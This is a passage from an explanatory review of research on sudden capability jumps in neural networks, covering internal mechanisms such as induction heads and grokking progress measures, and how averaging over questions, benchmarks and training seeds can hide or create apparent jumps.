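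No independent group appears to have repeated the POLCA experiments. Michaelov and Arnett found quick changes beneath a gradual average, which they consider consistent with the idea of hidden breakthroughs. But they chose the skill in advance and measured accuracy, so they did not test whether POLCA's groups or directions are real. A replication would have to resolve some inconsistencies in the published settings. The POLCA paper gives the interval between checkpoints in the addition experiment as both 20 steps and 5 steps. For the Wikipedia model, it lists 30 directions, one every 750 steps, which would take 22,500 steps, but training lasted 14,000. The code is public, so other researchers can check which settings produced the results and repeat the experiments with new seeds.

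## What changes inside a model before and during a jump?

A sudden gain on a test could come from an equally sudden change inside the network. Or the parts that produce the gain could form gradually and have little effect on the answers until the last one is in place. In that case, someone who measured the parts directly could predict the gain, even if they couldn't predict it from the loss.

### Attention heads that form suddenly

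Much of the evidence concerns attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information from one token to another. For each token, a head assigns weights that add up to 1 to other tokens in the text, then mixes information from those tokens in proportion to the weights. These weights make up the head's attention pattern, which researchers can examine at any checkpoint.

Some attention heads copy from earlier text. If a story mentions "Elena Markov" and later reaches "Elena" again, an induction head raises the probability that "Markov" comes next. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes how two heads in different layers do this together. The head in the earlier layer adds to each token a record of the token before it, so "Markov" now has a record that it followed "Elena". The induction head, in the later layer, gives most of its attention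 weight to the token with that record and makes the model more likely to repeat that token.

Researchers at the AI company Anthropic followed 34 transformers through training. To measure how much a model gained from earlier text, they subtracted its average loss on the 50th token of a passage from its average loss on the 500th. In models of every size with more than one layer, most of this gain appeared during a short period early in training, and induction heads formed in the same period.

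This jump left a visible bump in the average training loss. Repetition is common in ordinary text, so copying probably helps with a large share of tokens. A skill that mattered for one token in 2,000 would not leave a visible bump.

Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture in ways that shifted when induction heads could form, and the gain from earlier text shifted to match. Switching the heads off in small models removed much of the gain. For large models, their evidence was mainly correlational. A later study, *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), found that the timing also matched in a small network that had to pick the right one of five labels, two of which appeared in the prompt. At first the network guessed between those two. Its loss then fell suddenly to almost zero, just as its induction heads began to favour the correct label.

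A similar change occurs in BERT, an older Google model that predicts missing words from the text on both sides. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) trained BERT with three random seeds and measured how well its attention patterns matched grammar. For each grammatical relation, such as an adjective and its noun, they picked the attention head whose strongest links most often joined the right two words. They then scored the model by the share of words that these heads linked correctly.

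The loss fell steeply between about steps 20,000 and 30,000 in every run. The attention score rose sharply at the start of this drop and then levelled off. Accuracy on BLiMP, a test that pairs acceptable sentences with unacceptable ones, rose sharply only after that, while the loss was still falling. Both rises remained under continuous metrics, so right-or-wrong scoring can't explain them. They also remained when the horizontal axis showed how far the weights had moved instead of the number of steps.

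Chen and colleagues tested whether the grammar scores depended on the attention patterns by adding a penalty to the training loss that discouraged attention between grammatically related words. The sudden rise in grammar scores disappeared. After 100,000 steps, accuracy was 67 percent, compared with 74 percent for ordinary BERT and 50 percent for guessing. So the model needed these patterns to reach its usual accuracy, but it could learn some grammar without them. The penalty may also have blocked other useful information from nearby words.

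Across 25 published BERT models with different seeds, though, the attention score was uncorrelated with grammatical ability. Perhaps differences in the score stop mattering once a model passes some threshold.

The BERT study also contains a possible case of hidden jumps, but only in the network trained with the penalty. The researchers tested how well this network could predict a missing word from short stretches of text. It improved in a series of jumps, first with the longest stretches and later with shorter ones, while its average validation loss fell smoothly. In ordinary BERT, the jumps for all lengths seemed to happen at the same time, during the visible drop in loss, but the checkpoints were too far apart to show whether they did.

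### Gradual progress under a flat loss

With induction heads and grammar, the internal measurements jumped too. But on parity problems, the network changes gradually inside even though the loss drops suddenly. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained several kinds of network on parity problems in which only k of the n input bits matter. The loss stayed flat for a long time and then fell abruptly.

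Barak and colleagues showed mathematically that the solution grows throughout the flat period without affecting the loss or the error rate, because training on average pushes the network slightly more towards the relevant bits than towards the others. The long wait and sudden drop are therefore not the result of random search, in which training would find the right positions by chance, even though the waiting time grew with n and k about as fast as it would in a random search.

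A simplified calculation shows how the loss can fail to reflect this. Suppose the answer depends on six bits, the network's connection to each has the same strength s, from 0 to 1, and the network gives the right answer a probability of (1 + s^6)/2. Raising s from 0 to 0.5 lowers the loss only from 1 bit to 0.98. Raising s to 0.75 lowers the loss to 0.76, and raising it to 1 lowers the loss to 0.

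This is much the same arithmetic as for a ten-token answer that must be entirely right, except that here the loss itself hides the progress. Measuring loss instead of accuracy therefore may not reveal gradual progress, even when the loss is measured on a single task.

Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, looked for such progress in transformers trained on ten standard computing tasks, such as adding binary numbers and finding the shortest path through a network. For each amount of training computation, they tried many settings and kept the model with the lowest loss. On six tasks, the loss fell slowly or barely at all as computation increased, then fell quickly. They saw similar drops within single training runs.

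Naidu and colleagues used linear probes, simple formulas fitted to predict a quantity, such as the carry in binary addition, from a network's internal activity. If a probe predicts the carry on new examples much better from the trained network than from one with random weights, the trained network must represent the carry in some accessible form. On 16-bit addition, the probes detected carries near the beginning of the sum while the loss was still flat. The researchers call internal representations that appear in this period "quiet features".

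In binary addition, having the carry might not help a network at first, because each digit of the answer is the parity of three bits (the two input digits and the carry). A network that has the carry but only one of the input digits still does no better than chance at predicting the answer digit.

To test whether the networks used these features, the researchers removed each one from the internal activity and measured the loss again. They also removed random directions for comparison.

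| Task | Feature | Loss before removal | Feature removed | Random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit addition | Carry | 7.5·10⁻¹⁰ | 0.031 | 7.8·10⁻¹⁰ |
| 16-bit addition | Next digit of the first number | 7.5·10⁻¹⁰ | 7.5·10⁻¹⁰ | 8.5·10⁻¹⁰ |
| 32-bit addition | Next digit of the first number | 1.5·10⁻¹⁰ | 0.79 | 3.5·10⁻⁵ |
| Searching a network | List of points still to explore | 0.0011 | 0.128 | 0.0046 |

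Removing the carry substantially hurt performance, but removing the next digit had no effect on 16-bit addition. A probe can therefore detect information that the network doesn't use, or that it also stores elsewhere.

The very low losses before removal show that these networks had already learned the tasks. The test is therefore good evidence that trained networks use the carry. It is weaker evidence that the carries detected during the flat period led to the drop, especially because many quiet features became harder to detect after the drop. The networks may have switched to a different representation. A more direct test would prevent the carry from forming early and check whether the drop came later. The penalty on BERT's attention provided this kind of test for grammar.

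### One progress measure, step by step

A probe shows whether a network represents some quantity. A progress measure is a number that improves steadily before a jump and reflects the mechanism behind it. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) built one for a small transformer that added two numbers modulo 113, keeping only the remainder after dividing the sum by 113.

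The network trained on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs, going through them 40,000 times. It soon got every training pair right but failed on the others. After about 10,000 passes, accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100 percent. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

The first step was to work out how the finished network did the sum. It treated numbers as positions on a circle, like the hours on a clock, and added them by rotation. For a frequency k, the number a becomes the angle 2πka/113. The network combined the angles for a and b, then scored each possible answer c. Apart from a weight on each frequency, the score was

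score of c ≈ sum over k of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

If c is right, every cosine equals 1. The network used five main frequencies, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A single frequency would barely separate the right answer from some wrong ones. With k = 14 alone, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, while the right answer scores 1. With all five weighted equally, the same wrong answer scores 1.4 and the right one scores 5.

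Several checks supported this description. The formula, with fitted weights, explained 95 percent of the variation in the network's scores. Removing the five key frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it.

The researchers then returned to the earlier checkpoints. At each one, they separated the network's calculation into waves of different frequencies, deleted all but the five key ones, and calculated the loss from what remained. This measure, which they call restricted loss, estimates how well the rotation method would do at that checkpoint if nothing else interfered. They also calculated what they call excluded loss by deleting the five key frequencies and keeping the rest. This deletion should barely raise the loss if the network has only memorised its training pairs, but should raise it much more if the network relies on rotation.

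Both measures changed steadily before accuracy on unseen pairs jumped. According to Nanda and colleagues, the network first memorises the training pairs, then gradually builds the general rotation method alongside the memorised answers. Finally, weight decay, a training rule that keeps shrinking the weights, removes what the network memorised. The jump comes during this last stage, when the rotation method already exists. Until then, noise from the memorised answers interferes with that method, according to the summary of the result in *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023).

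This sequence may have little to do with jumps in language models. The network trained on the same few thousand examples over and over, and its training loss was already very low before the jump. Language models train on most of their text far fewer times, so memorised answers are less likely to hide a general method. The quiet features are a closer parallel, because Naidu and colleagues used each training example at most once.

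### Bringing out an ability one checkpoint early

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for the internal change behind sudden gains in models trained on ordinary text. They used Pythia models with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, with ten seeds at each size. Each task was a single prompt with one correct next token. In the copying task, the prompt listed the numbers from 1 to 9, then repeated them up to 8, so the right answer was 9. The other tasks were to complete a word that had appeared earlier, continue a numbered list, and choose the right name in a sentence about two people.

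An ability counted as present if the right token was the model's most probable choice at the end of training, and the first checkpoint where this was true marked when the model learned it. All the models with 160 and 410 million parameters learned the copying task, but some of the smaller ones never did. Larger models learned it earlier on average, although the timing varied between models of the same size trained with different seeds. Choosing the right name was harder, and many models with more than 100 million parameters never learned to do it.

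In the runs shown, the probability of the right token stayed very low and then rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next. Probability is a continuous metric, so right-or-wrong scoring didn't create the rise. But a graph of probability can hide earlier progress. An increase from one in 100,000 to one in 100 looks almost flat on a scale from 0 to 1, although it lowers the loss on that token by about 10 bits. Plotting the loss on the same token would show whether it fell before the jump.

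Baherwani and colleagues compared the first checkpoint that solved each task with the one just before it. They ran the later checkpoint on the prompt and recorded every head's attention pattern. Then they ran the earlier checkpoint on the same prompt but replaced one head's pattern with the one recorded from the later checkpoint, leaving the earlier weights unchanged. This is a form of activation patching.

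They repeated the test for every head and ranked the heads by how much each replacement raised the probability of the right token. They left out heads that had only shifted weight towards the first token of the prompt, a common pattern that reveals little about the task. Replacing the patterns of the 16 highest-ranked heads together recovered most of the later checkpoint's performance, and replacing fewer heads recovered less. On the copying task, two of the heads had gone from spreading their weight almost evenly to forming the pair of patterns that Olsson and colleagues described.

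The earlier checkpoint could therefore already turn the right attention patterns into the right answer, but it didn't yet produce those patterns itself. A sudden improvement in behaviour can thus depend on one late change combined with parts the model already had.

However, the patching test gives the earlier checkpoint a lot of help. The main part of a copying task is finding the right place in the text, and the later checkpoint's attention patterns supply that location. The researchers also selected the 16 heads by their effect on the same prompt they used for the final test. It would be stricter to choose the heads using some prompts and test them on others.

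They checked whether different copying prompts depended on the same heads. For each of seven models with 410 million parameters, they took the top 16 heads for each of two prompts and divided the number of heads in both sets by the number in at least one. This overlap averaged 23 percent, compared with about 5 percent for random sets. In one model it was 7 percent, barely above chance. So the heads selected on one prompt are often not the ones that matter most on another.

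Ordinary text has no known correct attention pattern, so the researchers also designed tasks that have one. In one task, a small transformer saw 16 random bits and had to predict 16 more, each of which was the parity of three of the first 16. The average loss had long flat stretches between sudden drops. Splitting the loss by output bit showed that each drop came from the model learning one bit. At one of these drops, between steps 2,500 and 3,000, two attention heads had begun to concentrate on the relevant positions.

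The researchers then retrained the network while constantly pushing every head towards the right positions. It learned the task almost at once, and its loss fell smoothly. Finding the positions had therefore caused the delay, since calculating the parity took little time once the network had them.

The delay also grew with the length of the text. In another task, each cell in a row depended on three neighbouring cells in the row before. With 512 cells per row, the networks made no progress in 10,000 steps, but with the push towards the right cells they began to improve after about 100 steps. This may help explain why abilities that depend on a few tokens in a long text appear late. However, the language models in the study all had fewer than a billion parameters, and the researchers acknowledge that more sophisticated abilities could develop differently.

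### What checkpoint spacing can hide

Researchers can't tell how a model changed between two saved checkpoints. The published Pythia checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart for nearly the whole run of 143,000 steps. A rise between neighbouring checkpoints takes at most 0.7 percent of the run, which is sudden by most standards. But in that interval the model processes about 2 billion tokens and updates its weights 1,000 times, so it could be improving steadily. Early in the run, the interval is also long relative to the training before it, since total training doubles between steps 1,000 and 2,000.

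The attention patterns and the answers both changed between the same two checkpoints. The patching test is evidence that the answers depended on the patterns, but with checkpoints this far apart, it can't show whether the patterns changed first or how long they took to form.

Even a sharp change in an attention pattern can come from a gradual change in the underlying scores. An attention head calculates a score for each token, then converts the scores into weights with an exponential function. For example, a head might be able to attend to 1,000 tokens that all start with a score of 0, while training steadily raises the score of one of them.

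| Score of one token | Its share of the attention |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 3 | 2% |
| 6 | 29% |
| 9 | 89% |
| 12 | 99% |

Most of the change in weight comes between scores of 3 and 9, so a plot of the weight would show a much more sudden change than a plot of the score. Internal measurements can therefore create the same confusion as test scores. Calling a change inside the network "sudden" is meaningful only for a particular quantity measured at a particular spacing.

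Closer checkpoints are practical for small models. In a side experiment, Baherwani and colleagues trained models with 160 million parameters for 5,000 steps, testing them every ten steps, to see whether training on artificial data first would make abilities appear earlier. The ability to complete a repeated word tended to appear earlier, but the ability to continue a list did not, though they had only four seeds. Testing this often could show whether a rise that looks instantaneous in the published Pythia runs takes ten steps or several hundred.

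### Measures built after the ability was known

Restricted loss would have given early warning of the jump in modular addition, but nobody could have calculated it during training. The calculation uses five key frequencies, which Nanda and colleagues took from the finished network and applied to its earlier checkpoints.

The measure doesn't transfer easily to other tasks either. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) reports that different kinds of modular arithmetic need different measures. A good sign of progress on addition is that a few frequencies come to dominate the weights, while a better sign for multiplication is that either the sine or the cosine parts do. Even for addition, changing the training settings can produce a different mechanism, according to earlier work reviewed in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm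 for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025).

Theory might eventually reduce the need for hindsight. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes how the frequencies emerge from random starting weights and uses this to explain the whole course of grokking. If researchers could identify early in a run which frequencies the model will end up using, they could track restricted loss during training. The forecast would still be for modular addition, one of the most thoroughly studied tasks in the field.

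The other studies also began with something already known. Earlier researchers had found grammatical attention in finished BERT models before Chen and colleagues tracked how it develops. Naidu and colleagues took the quantities for their probes from standard algorithms, and Baherwani and colleagues located each jump before examining the checkpoints on either side. If nobody had anticipated an ability, a developer would have no list of features to probe and no later checkpoint to take attention patterns from. Progress measures are more practical when researchers have already found the mechanism in one model and want to know whether it is forming in the next.

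## What does averaging over questions and benchmarks hide or create?

Developers can compare test scores without knowing what to look for inside a model. But a test score averages over questions, and an index of AI progress combines the scores of many tests, so both can hide jumps, as average loss can. They can also stay flat because gains on some questions cancel losses on others, then seem to jump when the cancelling stops.

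### Gains and losses that cancel

Suppose a four-option test has equal numbers of easy and hard questions, and six models of increasing size take it.

| Model | Easy questions | Hard questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 30% | 20% | 25% |
| 3 | 35% | 15% | 25% |
| 4 | 40% | 20% | 30% |
| 5 | 45% | 25% | 35% |
| 6 | 50% | 30% | 40% |

Over the first three models, accuracy on the easy questions rises from 25 to 35 percent while accuracy on the hard ones falls from 25 to 15, so the average stays at the level of guessing. Accuracy on the hard questions then starts to rise, and the average climbs by 5 points with each model. Accuracy in each group never changes by more than 5 points from one model to the next, but someone who saw only the last column would think the first three models had learned nothing and the ability appeared in the fourth.

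The average only bends in this example, but it would jump if scores on the hard questions recovered faster. If the fourth model scored 55 percent on them, the average would rise from 25 to 47.5 percent in one step. The jump would be real for the hard half of the questions, and larger than the average shows.

The average can look flat even if the two trends don't cancel exactly. If 60 percent of the questions were easy, the third model would average 27 percent. On a 100-question test, the standard error of a score near 25 percent is about 4 points, so a 2-point rise would be within sampling error.

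A score of 15 percent on four-option questions is below the 25 percent expected from guessing. Unless the test is so short that bad luck could explain the score, the model must have learned something that leads it to wrong answers. An average that stays flat at chance can therefore hide changes in the model.

### U-shaped curves under apparent jumps

Wu and Lo found opposing trends of this kind in six tasks on which performance seems to improve suddenly, including BIG-bench tests of arithmetic, Hindu knowledge, conceptual combinations and analogies. For each task, they identified an emergence threshold, the scale at which performance begins to climb. They then scored each question's difficulty using the answers of all the models below the threshold, and grouped the questions from easiest to hardest.

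As models grew, performance on the hardest questions fell and then rose, while performance on the easiest rose, fell and then rose steadily. The groups in between had intermediate shapes, and the patterns were stronger on some tasks than on others. Marking answers right or wrong didn't create these patterns, because the metric, the TC Brier score, is continuous.

The overall score rose sharply when performance on the easy questions began to improve for the second time, because by then performance on the hard ones was improving too. Wu and Lo compare the curve for easy questions to deep double descent, in which a network's performance on new data gets worse and then better again as the network grows.

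Slice-and-Sandwich is a forecasting method based on these curves. Among models below the threshold, the overall score shows no trend to extend, but the scores on easy and hard questions each do. The method therefore fits a separate curve to each group using only those models, extends both curves, and combines them into a forecast of the overall score.

The forecast depends heavily on the shape of the fitted curves. If we extended the first three rows of the table in straight lines, the easy questions would reach 40 percent and the hard ones 10, and the forecast would stay at 25 percent. A forecaster can predict the rise only if the small models' results already contain signs of the turn, or by choosing a curve that turns. The sorting rule also uses the threshold, which Wu and Lo could locate because they had results from models beyond it.

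### How sorting can produce the same curves

Wu and Lo measured question difficulty with the same small models whose curves they then plotted. This circularity could produce a U-shaped curve and an inverted-U curve even if every model answered at random.

Suppose the small models give each of four options a probability of 25 percent. The medium-sized models are more confident but no better informed. On each question, they all give 70 percent to the same randomly picked option and 10 percent to each of the others. A large model splits its probabilities the same way but makes its own random picks. If we sort the questions by the small and medium-sized models' results, the "easy" quarter will be the questions on which the medium-sized models happened to pick the right option.

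| Models | Probability of the right option, "easy" quarter | The other questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Medium-sized | 70% | 10% | 25% |
| Large, not used for sorting | 25% | 25% | 25% |

The easy questions follow an inverted U and the others follow a U, even though every model is guessing. Wu and Lo's curves could therefore be an artefact of the sorting rule, but this can't explain why the overall score rises beyond the threshold. Finding the curves in six tasks doesn't rule out an artefact, because the same rule could have the same effect on all six.

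The simplest safeguard is to sort the questions using one set of models and plot the results of another set of the same sizes. In the example, new medium-sized models making their own random picks would average 25 percent on both groups, and the curves would disappear. If the curves remained, they would reflect something reproducible about the questions, though not necessarily difficulty. For instance, if medium-sized models usually chose the longest option, the "easy" questions would be the ones where the longest option was right.

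Researchers could also sort questions by something they can measure without running a model, such as the number of digits in a sum or the share of people who answer correctly. As another check, they could shuffle each model's scores among the questions, then sort and plot them as before, to see how deep a U independent noise can produce. This would underestimate the artefact when models share errors, because shuffling each model's scores separately breaks them up.

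### Grouping tasks by their curves

Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs*, group tasks by how performance on them scales. They argue that no single formula fits a whole test set, because its tasks differ too much in difficulty. For each task, they list the results from the smallest model to the largest and call this list a difficulty vector. A clustering algorithm then groups tasks with similar vectors. The algorithm determines the number of groups, but each group must have a minimum size so that its average fluctuates less.

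Results on most tasks improved with every increase in model size, which makes U-shaped curves less likely as a general explanation of jumps. But the two studies used different sets of tasks, and a minority of tasks that get worse before they improve could still flatten an average.

Grouping questions by their observed accuracy curves can also produce jumps from pure noise. Suppose five models of different sizes each guess once at 1,000 four-option questions. On about 26 of the questions, the three smallest models will be wrong and the two largest right. If a program grouped these questions together, accuracy would appear to jump from 0 to 100 percent between the third and fourth models. If the same models guessed again, accuracy on these questions would be about 25 percent at every size.

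Collecting many answers per question would remove most of this noise but not the effects specific to a single training run, which researchers can check for only by training again with other seeds.

A minimum group size reduces noise but can hide rare skills. If the minimum is 20 and only five questions depend on a skill, the program must leave those five out or combine them with at least 15 others. In a group of 20, a jump from 0 to 100 percent on the five questions would raise the group's average accuracy by only 25 percentage points.

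### Why pooled scores are easier to predict

Pooling scores across tasks makes them easier to forecast, for much the same reason that it hides jumps. In *How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?*, David Owen (2024) extrapolated scores across a tenfold increase in training compute. His average error was about 6 percentage points for the combined score on BIG-bench Hard, a subset of 23 difficult tasks, and about 18 points for individual BIG-bench tasks.

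If forecasting errors of 18 points on each of 23 tasks were independent, averaging would reduce the error to about 4 points. The measured error of 6 points suggests that forecasts for different tasks tend to miss in the same direction, although the comparison is rough. A jump from 0 to 100 percent on one task would move the combined score by 4.3 points, which is less than the usual forecasting error, so a forecast can be fairly accurate for the combined score and still miss an ability completely.

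Choosing a smaller set of tasks doesn't solve this. *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?* (2023) describes a search through 5,000 candidate sets for a small set of BIG-bench tasks that could stand in for the whole suite. The best set of four included five-digit subtraction, the best set of eight included four-digit multiplication and tracking the state of a chess game, and the two sets had no task in common. Either many small sets work about equally well or the choice was partly luck. In both cases, tasks chosen because they predict the rest of the suite are poorly suited to detecting an ability that departs from it.

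### A steady index and a sudden benchmark

A pooled score can look different from a single benchmark, as a recent case shows. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which gives each model one number based on at least four benchmark scores, drawn from more than three dozen benchmarks. Epoch estimates the models' capabilities and the benchmarks' difficulties together, so it can compare models that took different tests. The units are arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

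OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 166 according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. That is a rise of about 15 points a year from GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, and is close to the 14 points a year that Epoch measured for the best models since September 2024.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, rose much faster. The technology news site The Decoder reported that every leading model scored below 1 percent when the benchmark launched in March 2026, with the best at about 0.5 percent. In September, Astra scored 62.7 percent on the organisers' Standard harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test and controls what it can remember between moves.

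In a simple mean of 40 benchmarks, even a rise this large would add only 1.6 points. The index isn't a simple mean, but it can also rise steadily while single benchmarks change quickly. Suppose a benchmark score follows an S-curve as the index C rises:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

Here D is the benchmark's difficulty and s sets how steep the curve is. Claude Opus 4.6, the best model on ARC-AGI-3 at launch, had an index score of 155. A rise in the benchmark score from 0.5 percent at index 155 to 62.7 percent at index 166 gives an s of about 0.53. The benchmark score would then rise from 10 to 90 percent over about 8 index points, which takes about seven months at the index's usual rate of increase. Two data points can't test this curve, but they show that the index can rise steadily while a benchmark score rises suddenly.

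### Why the comparison isn't a scaling curve

The horizontal axis is calendar time, and the companies haven't disclosed how much computation they used to train the models. The companies also use different training methods. We therefore can't tell how much of the rise on ARC-AGI-3 came from scale, or whether similar models of increasing scale would have shown a jump.

Scores also depend heavily on the harness. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9 percent with ARC Prize's Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations. With the Standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model saves, Astra's score ranged from 38.6 percent at medium reasoning effort to 62.7 percent at the maximum. OpenAI reports that changing two harness settings tripled the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. One problem was that the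 harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action.

The Standard harness gives the closest comparison with ARC Prize's March tests, which used the same prompt for all models and no custom harness. But the two set-ups may not have been identical. ARC Prize also revised five metrics after Astra's launch, according to *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026).

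Part of the steepness comes from the scoring rule. For each level, ARC Prize divides the number of actions a human needs by the number the model needs and squares the result, up to a maximum of 1. A model that takes ten times as many actions as a human gets 1 percent, as The Decoder explains. Improving from ten times as many actions to five times would add 3 points, while improving from twice as many to the same number as a human would add 75. A steady gain in efficiency would therefore look slow at first and sudden later.

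Averaging within the benchmark also hides differences. In tests with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 percent on a familiar environment with a harness written for it and 0 percent on an unfamiliar one, so the mean of about 49 percent would be far from both scores.

### What one index number combines

The index can also hide which model is better at a particular kind of work. Astra scored 166 overall and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. But Fable led by 167 to 164 on Epoch's separate index for software engineering, while Astra scored a record 170 on the mathematics index.

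The best score across all models can start rising faster even if no group of models improves faster than before. Epoch AI finds that the best index score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, compared with 6 points a year for models without this training. If each group followed its own straight line, the best overall score would rise faster once reasoning models took the lead. That may not be the whole explanation, because Epoch AI also finds a 90 percent acceleration starting in April 2024, five months before those models appeared. Its later work on acceleration examines four metrics, including a combined mathematics index, instead of relying on the main index alone.

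More recent figures suggest the index itself may have jumped. The website Globaia, using Epoch's data, puts the best score at 174 in November 2026, for Claude Fable 5.2. That is 8 points above Astra's September score, a gain that would have taken about seven months at the earlier rate. Some of the difference may come from Epoch recalculating the whole index when it adds models and benchmarks. For example, Globaia gives the first GPT-4 a score of 122, while an earlier Epoch table gave it 126.

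Combining different companies' models can also change the trend. Globaia reports an analysis by METR, an independent evaluator, of Anthropic's released and internal models. On Anthropic's version of the index, these models improved by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and 29 points a year afterwards, or 1.9 times as fast. Adding other companies' models reduced the speed-up to 1.4 times. METR thinks the lower figure may be more accurate if Anthropic was catching up with its competitors, but too low if those companies had tuned their earlier models more closely to the benchmarks.

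Models at the top of the index can lack abilities that matter to users. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's work. None of them, including the two with the highest index scores, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

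## What does averaging over training runs hide?

Most scaling curves have one training run per model size, because repeating a large run costs as much as the first. For example, the main experiments in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) use a single run for each configuration because of limited computing power. With only one run, a larger model may have gained an ability only because of a lucky random seed. Averaging several runs reduces the effect of luck, but it can hide that some runs learned the ability and others didn't.

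### A mean that describes no model

Suppose a model scores 90 percent on a test of a skill if it learns the skill during its training run, and 0 percent if it doesn't. Suppose also that the chance of learning the skill rises steadily over five model sizes.

| Model size | Chance of success | Mean score | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 27% | 0% |
| 2 | 40% | 36% | 0% |
| 3 | 50% | 45% | 0% and 90% equally |
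| 4 | 60% | 54% | 90% |
| 5 | 70% | 63% | 90% |

The mean rises by 9 points with each increase in model size, while the most common score (the mode) jumps from 0 to 90 percent. At the middle size the mean is 45 percent, a score that no model gets.

A researcher who trained one model per size would see a single clean jump about 29 percent of the time, and that jump could fall between any two neighbouring sizes. About 66 percent of the time, the score would drop from 90 back to 0 at least once. A published curve that covers many sizes and never drops back is therefore some evidence that the chance of success rose steeply, though weaker evidence if someone picked the curve out of hundreds because it looked like a jump.

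Averaging three runs per size doesn't help much, because the mean can only be 0, 30, 60 or 90 percent, and its standard error at the middle size is 26 points. With 100 runs, the standard error falls to 4.5 points.

### Hundreds of runs of the same small network

Zhao and colleagues trained enough small transformers to see the whole distribution of results, using 200 random seeds per model size for addition and 250 for counting. They increased the size by adding either layers or attention heads. For addition, the networks practised on numbers of up to 35 digits and then had to add 40-digit numbers. The networks wrote each answer backwards, with hints marking the position of each digit. For counting, they practised on sequences of up to 30 numbers and then had to produce sequences of 60. The longer problems test whether a network has learned a general method.

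At many sizes, the training runs formed a low cluster and a high one in accuracy on the longer sums. As the networks grew, the mode jumped while the mean climbed more smoothly, much as in the table. The share of runs above 20 percent accuracy also rose gradually, as did those runs' average accuracy, except for a larger change between two and three layers. Zhao and colleagues conclude that a curve looks sudden when the run at one size happens to land in the low cluster and the run at the next size lands in the high one.

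On the counting task, with depth fixed at four layers, mean accuracy fell and then recovered as the researchers added attention heads. Among runs with at least 50 percent accuracy, the mean rose throughout, so the overall mean fell because runs became less likely to reach that threshold. Wu and Lo had attributed U-shaped curves to differences between questions, but differences between runs can also produce them.

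### Two clusters under a continuous score

Exact scoring could exaggerate the split between runs, so the researchers also took the highest loss on any token in each answer and averaged these losses over the test. This score changes smoothly with the model's probabilities, yet the addition runs still formed two clusters. On the counting task, the failed runs were more spread out and the split was harder to see.

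They used the highest loss on any digit in an answer because errors are rare and the mean would obscure them. If the loss is 10 bits on one digit out of 40 and almost zero on the rest, the mean is 0.25 bits. However, successful and failed runs that differ sharply on this measure might hardly differ on any digit except the hardest one in each answer.

### The size at which success becomes possible

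In every training run, the smallest networks failed to add the longer numbers, so their scores formed a single low cluster. At three layers, or at two heads per layer, a second cluster of runs abruptly appeared, already with high accuracy. Zhao and colleagues call this threshold the minimum capacity for the task.

The mode jumped only at a larger size. Someone who trained one network per size would therefore probably overestimate the size needed to learn the task. On counting, one-layer networks were almost perfect at the lengths they were trained on, but they failed on longer sequences with every seed and at any width.

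The available network sizes limit the evidence for a sharp minimum. Networks have whole numbers of layers, and going from one head to two doubles the width, so there were no sizes in between to test. Even 200 failures in 200 runs are compatible with a success rate of up to about 1.5 percent, so smaller networks may have been able to succeed, but only rarely. An appendix also lists two-layer networks among those with the clearest split on addition, which is hard to reconcile with a minimum of three layers.

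### Two rules for forming a question

The researchers found a similar split in small language models that learned to turn statements into questions. To turn "The dog that can't bark will run" into a question, a model has to move "will" to the front. A simpler rule, moving the first auxiliary verb, gives "Can't the dog that bark will run?" Both rules worked on every question in the training data. The researchers varied the share of other training sentences with nested clauses like this one, which favour the correct rule. For each setting, they trained 80 models with different random seeds.

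When 90 percent of those sentences were nested, most three-layer networks scored around 70 percent on new sentences where the rules disagreed. Most six-layer networks scored 100 percent, but some scored 0. Each six-layer network applied one rule consistently, and the few that had learned the wrong rule did much worse than typical three-layer networks. Some networks learned the wrong rule even when all the sentences were nested.

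Averaging over runs didn't always produce a gradual curve here. Mean accuracy over the 80 seeds jumped from near zero to about 80 percent once nested sentences reached 10 percent of the training mixture. The chance of success must have changed abruptly with the training data, so a smooth rise in probability can't explain every jump.

### Restarting part of a language model

Training a large language model from scratch 80 times would be very expensive, so Zhao and colleagues started with two already trained models from the Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. They replaced the weights of the last attention layer and the output layer with random ones, then trained the whole model further on mixtures of news text and MMLU training questions. The main text gives 80 restarts per mixture, but an appendix gives 20 for the larger model.

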